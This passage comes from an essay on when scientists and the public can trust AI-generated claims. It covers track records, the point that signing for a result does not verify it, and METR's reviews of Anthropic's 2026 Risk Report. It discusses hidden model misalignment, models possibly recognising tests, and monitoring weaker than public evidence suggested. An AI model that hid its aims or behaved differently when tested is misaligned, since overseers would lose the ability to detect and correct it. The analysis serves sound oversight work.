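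One reply is to treat a scientist and her AI as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. Koskinen doubts that this fits the usual account of trust in science, because the scientist would be answering for a process she can't follow. Signing for the result would still give her a reason to be careful and let others know whom to ask for a correction, but it would not be evidence that the result is right.

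A good track record seems enough to justify trusting an AI on tasks where mistakes come to light. For example, astronomers will soon notice if a radio search wastes telescope time on false alarms. But when nobody can check an AI's claims, the lack of known errors doesn't show that the claims were right. The AI's record on checkable claims is relevant if the uncheckable ones are similar, but that similarity is in doubt.

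### An outside judgement on incomplete evidence

When people can't check a claim themselves, they can ask someone more expert to examine the evidence, as with Anthropic's claims about its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argued, among other things, that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones, where *misalignment* means pursuing aims that people did not intend. It also listed weaknesses in its case, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

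In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

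That last doubt greatly reduces what the favourable conclusion is worth. Suppose a reader thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If it is low, the assessment will say so 95% of the time. If it is high, suppose the assessment would still call it low 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "low" then leaves the reader with

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.076

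or 7.6%, hardly less than before. If the assessment missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would bring the figure down to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but astronomers make the same calculation when they use planted signals to decide how much it means that a search found nothing.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR saw much more private data in a later assessment, which dealt with AI models speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

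*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders therefore have a better-informed opinion to go on than they had in October, but they can't check how METR reached it. Giving a second evaluator the same private evidence would allow the assessment to be repeated independently without making the evidence public.
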